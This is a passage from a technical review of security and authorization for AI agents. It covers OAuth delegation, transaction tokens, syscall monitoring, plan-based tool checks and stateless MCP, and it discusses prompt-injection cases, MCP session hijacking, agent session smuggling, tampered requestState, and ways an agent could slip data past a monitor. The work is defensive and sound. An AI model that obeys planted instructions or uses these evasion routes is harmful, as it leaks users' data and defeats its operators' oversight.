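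In an earlier trial, a model paid a legitimate bill twice, and the check allowed both payments because each was within the task's limits.

### Watching system calls

A check in the harness works only for actions that go through the harness. An agent on a supercomputer often runs programs and opens files directly, so Li and colleagues put their check in the operating system. Their system, AEGIS, uses what they call behavioural attestation, continuous evidence that an agent is staying within declared limits. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) had already included "behavioral attestation" in a broader design for agent identity, although Li and colleagues present the concept as new.

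AEGIS works in five steps:

1. **Profile.** Before the agent starts, a person writes a constraint profile, chooses a ready-made one, or has a language model derive one from the task. The profile lists which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which programs it may run, how much data it may move, and whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job on the cluster.

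2. **Monitoring.** A monitor on each machine records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It watches the calls for opening, reading and writing files, connecting to the network, sending data, and starting programs.

3. **Evidence.** Every second, the monitor signs a summary of what the agent did and sends it to a central verifier.

4. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, and raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, unless the profile allows this.

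5. **Response.** Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, withdraws its access to files, pauses its job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tried four attacks on a 256-core machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them.

| Attack | How it works | Data sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | The attacker plants text in a shared project folder | 68 bytes |
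| Shared machine | Another user's job leaves text in a temporary folder | 50 bytes |
| Supply chain | A compromised tool returns hidden instructions | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One agent leaves data for another, which sends it out | 503 bytes |

The median delay before detection was about 500 milliseconds for every attack, because the team launched each one halfway through a one-second reporting interval and the next summary revealed it. The delay was 50 milliseconds with summaries every 100 milliseconds, and five seconds with summaries every ten seconds.

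These attacks were probably over within that half second. In a separate run of the same four attacks, the total amounts leaked were 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. Three of these totals match what the agents had sent before detection in the other run. A password fits into 50 bytes. AEGIS might interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but the company would still have to replace any password the agent had seen. Silverlock's design, by contrast, refuses the request before any data leaves.

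### Four attacks and 42 ordinary actions

The paper says that constraints alone detect 75% of attacks, or three out of four, and that adding signatures (known patterns of injected text) raises this to 100%. The signatures caught the supply-chain attack, which the team had designed to contain a recognisable pattern. The signature layer is off by default.

The other three detections needed more than a list of permitted files. One depended on a limit on data volume, one on recognising sensitive files, and one on comparing agents with each other. Switching off any one of these checks let exactly one attack through, and a profile that only restricted file paths caught none. So the 75% mainly reflects how the team matched four attacks to four checks, and can't be used to predict what share of real attacks AEGIS would stop.

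Li and colleagues also compared AEGIS with other kinds of defence. Inspecting outgoing traffic, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none. But the team built both the other defences and the attacks, and attacks designed by someone else could produce a different ranking.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows totaling 42 actions, some of them close to the permitted limits. If the actions were a random sample, this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% at the 95% confidence level (0.93^42 ≈ 0.05). At 7%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would set off about 70 false alarms an hour. The real rate may be far lower, but 42 actions are too few to show that.

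The performance overhead looks acceptable. At the one-second setting, the verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The monitor slowed file opening by 24% and reading by 28% in worst-case tests that did nothing else. In a controlled study with a more realistic mix of work, total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4.0% with 500.

The experiment shows that system-call monitoring can catch agents that break a well-written profile, with reasonable overhead. It doesn't test an attacker who knows the profile and could have the agent hide data in its requests to the company that runs its language model, which travel over an encrypted connection the agent needs. The agent would break no rule as long as it kept the amount of data below the volume limit and opened only permitted files. For Alice's report, the monitor would also record that B connected to R but not which ledger B requested,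 so R would still need its own check.

### Who writes the policy

All these designs need someone to say what a task requires. A person can do that for a nightly reconciliation, which is the same every time, but Alice's requests to agent A may be different every day.

Silverlock suggests starting with a template and using the logs to improve it. If a permission goes unused through many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If tasks keep failing when a permission is refused, the system proposes adding it. A person has to approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine, and an unused permission might be there for emergencies. Changes apply only to future tasks.

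The alternative is to let a language model write the policy from the user's request. Zhu and Wang (2026) built such a system in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* and concluded that the main remaining problem was the precision of the permissions it produced. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't.

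Shavit, who works at the identity security company Silverfort, measured the effects of such mistakes. In his system, a model sees the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes a plan before the agent reads any outside data, so planted text can't influence the plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need, any inputs that the request determines, and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan in a few millionths of a second.

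In one test task, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the check blocks the email.

Shavit applied the check to recorded runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a public set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. The table covers the 76 tasks he set aside for the final test. An attack counts as successful if the check would have allowed its first harmful step, such as sending or changing something.

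| What the plan restricts | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks with any flag | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and inputs | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, inputs and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and inputs, but not lookups of the user's own data | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of tools accounts for most of the attacks stopped. Checking the order as well stops a few more but nearly doubles the share of tasks with a blocked call, mainly because agents often do the right steps in a different order from the plan. The last row looks like the best compromise. Looking something up in Alice's own calendar does no harm until the agent sends the result somewhere, and the check still covers sending.

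A simpler method did almost as well. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model picks the relevant tools beforehand and the agent never sees the rest. With that defence, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without any defence. Shavit doesn't claim to have beaten it, and the results aren't directly comparable. A recording can't show whether a live agent would try another route after a refusal, either to finish its work or to carry out the attack.

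Shavit also ran a live test on a newer model, GPT-5.2. It ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, so a defence had nothing to prevent. Newer models may need these checks less than the table suggests, but 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The attack also used a fixed, public text, and Shavit didn't test an attacker who adapts the wording to the model or the check.

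### Asking a person

When a check refuses an action that may be legitimate, the company can let the task fail or ask a person to decide. If it asks, a finance department that runs 200 tasks a day would have to review about 50 flagged tasks, nearly all of them harmless, even with the best compromise in Shavit's table. Silverlock compares this to User Account Control in Windows, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped reading the prompts.

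In his design, people approve new templates and a few high-risk actions that are already within a task's ceiling. They can't give a task more access while it is running, so a hijacked agent can't get more by repeatedly asking Alice. The drawback is that a task with a poor template fails and has to start again.

Shavit gave the flagged calls to a second model instead. This model receives the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the data that the tools returned, where an attacker would plant instructions. On one set of plans, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that were flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% and approved none of 226 harmful calls. An attacker could still try to pass instructions to the second model through a call's inputs, which it does receive, and nobody has tested this.

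### Harm within the permitted actions

Suppose the planted memo tells B to leave a large loss out of the report. B reads the right ledger, sends the report to the right person, and never exceeds its permissions. Every decision about its actions is correct, but Alice still gets a false report. To catch this, the company has to check the content, for example by having a separate program compare the report's totals with the ledger.

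Checks on actions also work less well when an agent serves several people. Silverlock describes a shared agent that summarises revenue data for Alice and then answers a question from Bob, who isn't allowed to see that data. The agent may not need a new request to R, because the figures are already in the text that the model reads. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can fully prevent this today. A company can run a separate agent for each person, or limit a shared agent to data that all its users are allowed to see.

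## Passing authority from agent to agent without passing the token

A task ceiling limits what agent A may do for Alice's report, but A delegates reading the ledger to agent B. B needs some of Alice's authority to get the figures from R. The simplest way for A to share that authority would be to send B its token.

### What happens if A forwards its token

Suppose Alice approves the report at 10:00. The authorization server gives A a token for calling B. The token's scope includes reading ledgers 1 to 3 and posting to the finance channel, which is everything the report might need. A sends the token to B, and B sends the same token to R.

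R should refuse the token because its audience is B, and accepting it would repeat the token passthrough mistake. If R accepts it, B can read three ledgers and post to the channel, although it only needs to read ledger 2. R will also log the read as A acting for Alice, with no mention of B.

The company could issue one token that both B and R accept. That would solve the audience problem, but B would still have too much access and R still couldn't detect B's involvement.

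### Acting as Alice or for Alice

B needs its own token, and the company has to decide whose name goes in it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the IETF standard for trading one token for another, describes two options. Under impersonation, the token names only Alice, and R can't tell B from her. Under delegation, it names both, so R knows that B is acting on Alice's behalf. An impersonation token can still be narrow, for instance valid for one ledger and one minute, but it doesn't show who used it.

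The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, wants agents to act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. Its white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), explains that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it, so nobody can later tell which of them did. The problem is worst with agents that operate a web browser, because they click through the same pages as the user and bypass the controls on programs that call a service directly.

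South thinks existing OAuth works well for an agent that uses tools inside one company while the user waits, but falls short when agents pass tasks to other agents. Permissions then have to narrow at each step, and R has to be able to verify the whole path back to Alice.

Delegation also depends on R reading the second name. If R's software reads only the subject field, it will treat B as Alice.

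### Exchanging the token at each hop

With token exchange, B trades the token it receives for one that fits its own job:

1. A sends B the task and a token whose audience is B.
2. B sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token" and adds an "actor token" that identifies B. It also logs in with its own certificate. It asks for a token with R as the audience and ledger 2 as the scope.
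3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether B may act for Alice. A field called `may_act` in the first token can help by naming B as an agent that may do so.
4. The server issues a new token, and B sends it to R.

| Field | What it means | Token that A sends to B | Token that B sends to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The person the work is for | alice | alice |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token | agent-b | ledger-service |
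| `scope` | What the token permits | ledgers:read channel:post | ledger-2:read |
| `exp` | When it expires | 10:10 | 10:06 |
| `act` | Who is acting for that person | `{"sub": "agent-a"}` | `{"sub": "agent-b", "act": {"sub": "agent-a"}}` |

(Real tokens give the time in seconds since 1970.) B made the exchange at 10:05 and got a token that lasts one minute, as in the standard's example.

In the standard's impersonation example, the client sends only a subject token, and the resulting token names only the user. If the server doesn't require B to authenticate, anyone who steals A's token can exchange it for more tokens.

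The exchange fixes all three problems with forwarding if the server has sensible rules. Jones and colleagues don't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, and the new token in their example is a bearer token, so the company has to narrow the token and bind it to a key itself. The exchange also doesn't link the two tokens, so revoking A's token won't cancel B's unless the company builds that in.

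### A history that R shouldn't rely on

The outermost name in the nested `act` field is the current actor, and the names inside it are earlier ones. Jones and colleagues say that R must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only.

Suppose the company has an agent C that reads email from strangers, and R's owner wants to refuse any ledger request that came through C. The standard doesn't allow the owner to do this by searching the `act` field for C. Only the server signs the finished token; the agents that handed the work on do not. A February 2026 note to the OAuth working group, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, describes how a dishonest agent could combine tokens from two unrelated jobs and get an honest server to sign a history that never happened.

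Several groups are trying to make the delegation history reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record the path, which differ in how much of it they disclose. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a verifiable record in a new field. The OAuth group added agents that act for users to its charter in June 2026, and by July several dozen individual drafts dealt with some part of agent identity or delegation, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), which is one of them.

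### One token for a whole request

Transaction tokens reduce the number of token exchanges. They come from systems in which one customer request passes through many internal services. The company's gateway exchanges the customer's access token for a transaction token, which each later service passes on unchanged.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys 100 Microsoft shares. The token contains the customer's identifier, a transaction number, the service that requested the token, and the order itself (buy, MSFT, 100). A hacked service in the middle of the chain can't change 100 to 1,000 without invalidating the signature.

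The token in the example lasts six minutes, and anyone who copies it can replay it until it expires. R can prevent this by accepting each transaction number only once, but it would then refuse B's second ledger request for the same report. The token doesn't prove who is calling, so B would still have to authenticate with its own certificate. The draft also forbids logging whole tokens, a rule that would have kept A's debugging file harmless.

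The token service must ensure the scope is no wider than that of the customer's original token. If it can't determine the original scope, it must refuse.

A token that never changes suits a share order better than Alice's report, because the order's details are fixed at the start, while A and B choose their steps as they go. Their token has to be broad enough for all those steps, and every agent in the chain receives all of that authority. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a service to get a narrower replacement, but warn that replacing tokens may defeat the tokens' main purpose.

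The draft is much further along than most. The OAuth group has reached consensus on it and planned to submit it for final approval in December 2026.

### Adding agents to transaction tokens

Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, a personal draft from May, adds a record of the agents involved. Each agent gets a replacement token before it calls the next service:

| Field | When A starts | After B gets a replacement |
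|---|---|---|
| `sub` | alice | alice |
| `act` | agent-a | agent-a |
| `originator` | agent-a | agent-a |
| `current_actor` | agent-a | agent-b |
| `hop_count` | 1 | 2 |
| `min_assurance_level` (optional) | low | low |

The last field is the lowest trust rating of any agent that has handled the request so far. Here the company has rated A low and B high, so the request keeps its low rating after B takes over. Without this rule, an untrusted agent could get better treatment by sending its requests through a trusted one. The hop count lets the token service stop two agents that keep passing a task back and forth.

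The draft makes token replacement routine, although Tulshibagwale and colleagues treat it with caution. The token service has to be available for each replacement. The draft requires replacement only if the company enforces rules that depend on the record, and otherwise just recommends it. If B skips the replacement, R receives a token that still lists A as the current agent.

A more awkward problem is that `act` now has two meanings. In a token from an ordinary exchange, the outermost name in `act` identifies the calling agent. In Raut's tokens, it identifies the first agent and never changes. If R applied the token exchange rule to one of Raut's tokens, it would mistake B for A. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single structure for `act` across several kinds of token. The April version of *Transaction Tokens For Agents* avoided the clash by using separate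 "actor" and "principal" fields, so the design may change again.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In all these designs, B has to contact a server to get its own token. With the other approach, A makes B's token itself.

Macaroons, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes in a survey of earlier work, do this with a keyed digest called an HMAC. Someone who has a key and a text can easily compute the digest, but nobody can feasibly work back from the digest to the key. Suppose the issuer has a secret key K and gives A a token with the digest s₀. A then adds two restrictions:

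- s₀ = HMAC(K, "token 81: read ledgers")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "ledger 2 only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 10:10")

A sends B the three texts and s₂. B can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the next key. B can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₁, which B can't compute from s₂. R knows K, so it can recompute the series and check that the last value is s₂.

The weakness is that R has to know K. Asor's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) objects that any service checking a macaroon also holds the key for making new ones. If ten services share K, an attacker who breaks into one of them can forge tokens that the other nine will accept.

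Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. A token is a series of signed blocks, each of which can contain restrictions written in a small logic language. R needs only the issuer's public key, which it can't use to forge tokens. Asor objects to Biscuit on practical grounds, because its data format isn't an IETF format and R has to run an engine for the logic language.

Several 2026 drafts therefore rebuild the idea from OAuth parts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, a draft from Huawei, also bind each token to a key. For Alice's report, this would work roughly as follows:

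1. The authorization server gives A a root token for ledgers 1 to 3, bound to A's key.
2. A writes a second token for ledger 2 only, with B's public key in it, and signs it with A's private key.
3. B sends R both tokens and signs the request with its own key.
4. R checks the server's signature on the root token, A's signature on the second token, and B's signature on the request. It then checks that A didn't give B more than A had.

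### How R can check that authority only shrank

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) requires that a service be able to verify, without calling a server, that the token at each hop carries no more authority than the token at the previous hop, back to a root the service trusts. If Pₙ is the set of requests that the token at hop n permits, the service must verify that Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ for every n.

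Macaroons meet this requirement without comparing anything, because R enforces every restriction in the series. If B adds "ledgers 1 to 9" to a token for ledger 2, a request must satisfy both restrictions, so B can still read only ledger 2.

In the other method, each token lists its full permissions, and R has to compare every pair of neighbouring tokens. Suppose A gives B access to ledger 2, B dishonestly writes a token for ledgers 1 to 9, and the next agent narrows that to ledgers 2 and 3. The last step looks valid on its own, but B never had permission to grant access to ledger 3. For this reason, *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) has the service check every link and reject the whole chain if any link fails.

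Lists, amounts and expiry times are easy to compare, but it is harder to decide whether "prepare the quarterly summary" falls within "read finance data", because the answer depends on what each service means by those names. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) limits both the tools an agent may call and the inputs it may give them, so R needs rules for comparing the limits on inputs. Niyikiza asked the OAuth group to review this part in particular.

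So R can check that authority only shrank, as long as a program can compare the permissions. With a token exchange, R sees only the final token and has to trust that the server narrowed it.

Even if authority never widens along the chain, B may still receive too much. A can pass on all its authority, because the rule allows Pₙ to equal Pₙ₋₁. A hijacked A could also write a valid token for a program that has no reason to access the ledgers. *AGENTCAP* (2026) limits this with explicit rules about which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how many times.

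### Does every hop have to go back to the issuer?

| | Token exchange | Transaction token | Token that the holder narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the issuer | At least one exchange per handover | One token per request, or one per agent in Raut's version | One root token per task |
| If the issuer is down | New handovers stop | Existing requests can finish if no agent needs a replacement | Handovers continue until the root token expires |
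| Revocation | The server refuses the next exchange; existing tokens run until they expire | The token runs out within minutes | R needs a list of revoked tokens or has to wait |
| Audit | The server can log every handover | All services can log the same transaction number | R gets the chain, but the issuer may never learn about B |
| Who checks that authority shrank | The server, if its rules require it | The token service | R |

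The load on the issuer is probably not a deciding factor between token exchange and self-narrowed tokens. Suppose A calls five agents and each of them calls three more, making 20 handovers. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks an hour would need 200,000 exchanges, or about 56 a second. With self-narrowed tokens, it would need only the 10,000 root tokens, or about three a second. But SPIRE would issue at least as many certificates as 56 a second for 100,000 agents with one-hour certificates.

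Outages are a better argument for self-narrowed tokens. If the authorization server fails for five minutes, B can't exchange its token, so Alice's report is delayed unless A can write B's token itself.

Revocation takes effect sooner when agents have to get each new token from the issuer. Suppose Alice cancels the report at 10:03. If B needs a new token from the issuer every minute, it loses access by 10:04. If A has already written B a token that lasts until 10:10, B can keep reading for seven minutes, and can write tokens for other agents in that time. South calls the problem largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow offline, and suggests limiting the number of uses as well as the time. R then has to count the uses, and if the token works at several services, they have to share the count.

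*AGENTCAP* requires the verifier to check revocation at every hop and never rely on an earlier check. That closes the gap, but the verifier then needs current revocation data, which gives up part of the advantage of working offline. The two approaches therefore differ less than their descriptions suggest. Exchange requires the agents to reach a server at each handover, while narrowing with prompt revocation requires R to reach one or at least receive frequent updates.

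The remaining difference is who approves each handover. With token exchange, the authorization server can refuse A's request to let B act for Alice. With self-narrowed tokens, A decides within the limits of its root token, and a planted memo can hijack A. For Alice's report, with two agents and one company, exchange looks like the better choice. Self-narrowed tokens make more sense for an agent that starts dozens of helpers for a few seconds each, if its root token is already narrow. A company could use both and require an exchange only before an agent changes data or makes a payment.

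### Tying a token to the agent's code and the current step

None of these tokens shows whether B is still the program the company approved, or whether reading the ledger is the next step of the job. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) adds checks for both.

Before an agent can run, the company registers a checksum of its prompt, tools and configuration with the authorization server. It also registers the workflow, meaning the steps of the job and their permitted order. Before B calls R, a small library in B's process recomputes the checksum and sends it to the server with the current step and the chain of agents so far. If everything matches, the server issues an "intent token" for that agent and that step, bound to the agent's own key. Two agents running in the same process therefore get different tokens, which an ordinary workload identity wouldn't give them.

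Goswami lists 12 threats, using a scheme called STRIDE:

| Category | Threats |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A copy of a registered agent; a replayed token; a fake version of the library |
| Tampering | Changes to a running agent; prompt injection; changes to the registered workflow |
| Elevation of privilege | A weak agent that steers a stronger one; skipped steps; scopes that are too broad |
| Repudiation | No proof of whose request led to an action; a forged chain of agents |
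| Information disclosure | Exposed prompts and settings |

STRIDE has a sixth category, denial of service, but none of the 12 threats belongs to it. This gap is notable because every new token depends on the server.

To test the design, Goswami built a system of four agents that finds and patches vulnerable software in a GitHub repository. Only one agent, the patcher, needs permission to change anything. Goswami ran the threats first against ordinary OAuth tokens and then against intent tokens, and reports that the new design blocked all the malicious requests. Goswami gives the overhead as below one millisecond in the abstract, but as below two milliseconds for the integrity checks in the list of contributions, where the figure may include an optional hardware check. Neither figure is strong evidence of low overhead, because the paper has no table of results and defers the full measurements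 to a later paper.

The checksum is also limited because it covers the prompt template but not the text that fills it in, and Goswami acknowledges that a legitimate value is hard to tell from an injected instruction. If B reads a planted memo in a ledger, B's checksum stays the same. If B then followed the memo, the workflow check would help against an unregistered step but not against misuse of a permitted one. The library also reports its own checksum, so an attacker could replace it with a fake that sends the genuine library's value.

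Upkeep may be the bigger obstacle, because the company has to re-register an agent whenever its prompt, tools or settings change, and also register every new workflow. As with task templates, this is easier for a patching system with one fixed job than for agents handling Alice's varied requests.

### Measurements on chains of agents, and a test that would settle more

The best available numbers come from *AIP* (2026), a design that uses Biscuit for chains of agents. Each extra block adds 340 to 380 bytes, so ten would add about 3.6 kilobytes. In a run with several agents and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the identity checks added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Unlike the simpler designs, the chained tokens blocked overlong chains and attempts to evade the audit record.

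These results show that checking a chain is fast, but not that it is better than returning to the issuer. *AIP* compared its tokens with no authentication and with plain JWTs, and leaves the comparison with a real OAuth system for later. Its timing suggests that speed won't determine which approach to choose. If 2.35 milliseconds is 0.086% of the run, the whole run took about 2.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent on other work. Three exchanges with the issuer, at an assumed 50 milliseconds each, would have added about 5%.

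A more useful test would run the same tasks with token exchange, with self-narrowed tokens, and with a mixture of the two, on chains of two, four and eight agents. The testers would switch off the issuer for five minutes and count the unfinished tasks. They would revoke Alice's approval halfway through and count the requests that services still accepted. They would hijack one agent in the middle of each chain and record what it managed to pass on. An investigator who hadn't seen the attack would then try to identify the responsible agent from the logs.

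The most important thing to measure would be how much unnecessary authority each agent receives. If A's software limits B to ledger 2 about as reliably as a central server would, the company gains little by sending every handover through the issuer. If A usually passes on all its authority, a service can verify every signature in the chain and still let B read all three ledgers.

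## Whether agents can do without sessions

Even a well-designed delegation token lets R act on an earlier decision until the token expires. Sessions extend this reliance on earlier decisions, because a system accepts or interprets new requests based on old ones. Removing sessions therefore seems a natural goal for zero trust. Engineers use the word "session" for at least four things, though, and the maintainers of MCP removed only one of them outright when they took sessions out of the protocol in July 2026.

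### Four things called a session

| Kind of session | What persists between requests | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The fact that Alice signed in at 10:00 | A thief with her cookie or token can act as Alice, and she keeps her access for a while after leaving the finance department |
| Transport connection | An open, encrypted link from B to R | R checks B's certificate when the link opens, and may go on accepting requests after the certificate expires |
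| Protocol identifier | A label that an MCP server uses to match a request to earlier ones | Anyone who guesses or copies the label may be able to join the exchange |
| Remembered context | The text that an agent has read and written so far | A planted instruction can affect later work, and one user's data can reach another |

Ending one of these doesn't end the others. The company can log Alice out while B still has her ledger figures in its context, or close B's connection to R while B's access token remains valid.

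### A recycled identifier

A session identifier is only as safe as the method the server uses to generate it. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes oatpp-mcp, a software library for MCP servers that identified each session by the memory address of its record. Computers reuse memory addresses, so a new client could receive an identifier that an attacker had already seen. The attacker could then send requests under that identifier, and the server would deliver the answers to the new client.

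In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude for an image-processing package and got the name of one the attacker had chosen. The attack gives the model false results, which it may then act on, but doesn't show the attacker the user's results. JFrog's advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10. The attacker needed network access to the server, and the server had to be using an older connection method.

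A random identifier would have stopped the guessing, but someone could still copy one from a log. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from MCP, describes a related fault in the protocol's official Python library. The library's session manager looked up a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the caller had created it, so any other logged-in user with a copy of the identifier could take over the session.

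### A dishonest partner in an A2A conversation

An attacker can exploit remembered context without stealing an identifier. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The attack relies on an A2A feature that lets a remote agent exchange several messages with its client before delivering a result.

Unit 42 built a financial assistant that passed requests for market news to a malicious research assistant. In one test, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the research assistant added its own instructions, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. In both tests the user received the news summary, and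 an ordinary chat window would probably have shown nothing else.

Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in A2A and had not seen anyone use the attack outside its own tests. Two demonstrations can't show how often the attack would succeed, but they show the limits of the identity checks in earlier sections. The financial assistant had contacted the research assistant first, so a valid certificate on every message would not have stopped the attack. Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards against impostors, but acknowledges that they don't help when a trusted agent turns malicious.

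It puts more weight on asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. It also suggests comparing each incoming message with the original request and ending the conversation if they diverge. That comparison would probably catch an unexpected share purchase more easily than a question about the client's investments, because the question fits a request for financial news quite well.

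### The same tool call before and after July 2026

The main test of whether agents can work without sessions is the MCP version dated 28 July 2026. The table compares how, under that version and the previous one, B asks an MCP server, M, to read ledger 2.

| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | B and M exchange protocol versions and capabilities, and M can issue a session identifier | Nothing, though B may ask M what it supports |
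| What the call contains | The session identifier, the tool's name and its inputs | The protocol version, B's capabilities, the tool's name and its inputs |
| Which copy of M can answer | The copy that holds the session, unless all copies share a store | Any copy |
| If M has a question for Alice | M sends it while the call stays open | M returns the question, and B repeats the call with her answer |
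| If the connection breaks before the answer arrives | B may be able to resume the stream | B has to send the call again as a new request |

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, servers also can no longer vary their list of tools between connections. Before, a server could offer extra tools after B had called a particular one. The list may still depend on the caller's permissions, but no longer on what the caller did earlier.

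The change doesn't affect authentication. If M uses OAuth, B sends an access token with every request in both versions. The new metadata doesn't authenticate B, because B fills in its own name and capabilities and nobody signs them.

Each Model Context Protocol request now repeats the tool's name in an HTTP header, which helps with access control because a gateway can block a tool without reading the body. The protocol requires servers to reject requests in which the header and body disagree, so that an attacker can't get a forbidden tool past the gateway by naming a permitted one in the header.

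### Why the maintainers removed sessions

The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), presents the change as a response to developers who wanted better reliability and scalability; security was not the main reason. Google, which helped start the working group behind the change, says the old sessions blocked its attempts to run MCP servers at scale. A session usually tied a client to one copy of the server, so it could be lost if that copy restarted or the load balancer sent the next request to a different copy.

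Alexander adds that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one for as long as they were running, and web clients typically started one for each page load. This matters for security because a permission granted "until the session ends" could have lasted a second with one client and a week with another.

Few servers seem to have relied on sessions for anything important. Alexander used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers and found that 90.0% never referred to the session identifier in their own code. Another 6.3% used it only to manage connections, while 2.5% stored application data under it and 0.5% stored login data. The sample doesn't include companies' private servers, which may rely on sessions more.

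### Handles

A server that needs to keep data between calls can now create a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary input. If B is assembling Alice's report through M, it might call a tool that creates a draft and returns the handle `rpt_7f3a`. B then includes `rpt_7f3a` each time it adds a section.

Handles let agents working together share some resources and keep others separate. In Alexander's example, several agents research products for one order. They need to share a shopping cart, but each needs its own web browser. A session either shares both or separates both. With handles, the agent in charge can give the other agents the same cart, while each of them creates its own browser.

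Handles also make requests easier to judge. Madabhushi (2026) compares two versions of a checkout tool in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* The session version takes no inputs, so neither the log nor a request for approval shows which cart the agent is about to buy. The handle version names the cart, which is the kind of detail that checks on individual actions need.

The drawback is that handles appear in more places than session identifiers did, such as chat histories and the instructions one agent gives another. M should therefore treat a handle as a name, like a bank account number, and check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. For Alice's draft, the caller to check is Alice, with B acting for her. If M recorded only B as the owner, B could open Alice's draft while working for Bob.

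This check won't catch every misuse. If B follows a planted memo and tries to paste the ledger into another of Alice's drafts, one that she shares with suppliers, M will allow it because Alice owns both drafts. To prevent this, the company would need a task limit that names the permitted draft.

On a server without any login, M can't check who is calling, so the handle becomes a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Alexander advises such servers to give handles at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime. An attacker making a billion guesses a second would then need more than 10²¹ years on average to find a particular handle, but copying one would be no harder than before. The advice applies to the many open servers that Zhou and colleagues found.

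### State that the client carries back

M sometimes needs an answer partway through a call, such as Alice's confirmation before it deletes three old drafts. M now ends the call by returning the question and a block of text called `requestState`, which records its progress. B's harness asks Alice, then repeats the call with her answer and the unchanged block. Any copy of M can continue from there.

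B's side holds the block in the meantime and could change it. Körbächer (2026) gives an example in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*. The block records that the server is at step 1 and about to delete three named files. A dishonest client changes the step to 2 and substitutes a different file, so the server skips the confirmation and deletes the wrong file.

M can prevent this by adding an HMAC, the keyed digest that macaroons use, or by encrypting the block in a way that reveals any change. An unchanged block can still cause harm if someone else uses it, or if B sends it again a week later or with a different request. M also needs to put Alice's identity, an expiry time and a digest of the original request inside the protected block. Even then, B could send a valid block twice before it expires. If the action must happen only once, M has to keep a record of the blocks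 it has accepted.

None of this proves that Alice answered the question. Her answer travels separately from the block, and a compromised harness could send "yes" without asking her. For a large payment, the company would need something like the approval in Ganesan's design, which Alice signs on her own phone.

### Task handles

An export that takes an hour can't keep a connection open the whole time. Under an official extension called Tasks, M returns a task ID immediately, and B uses it to check progress, answer questions, cancel the job or collect the result. Anyone else with the ID could do the same if M doesn't check who is asking.

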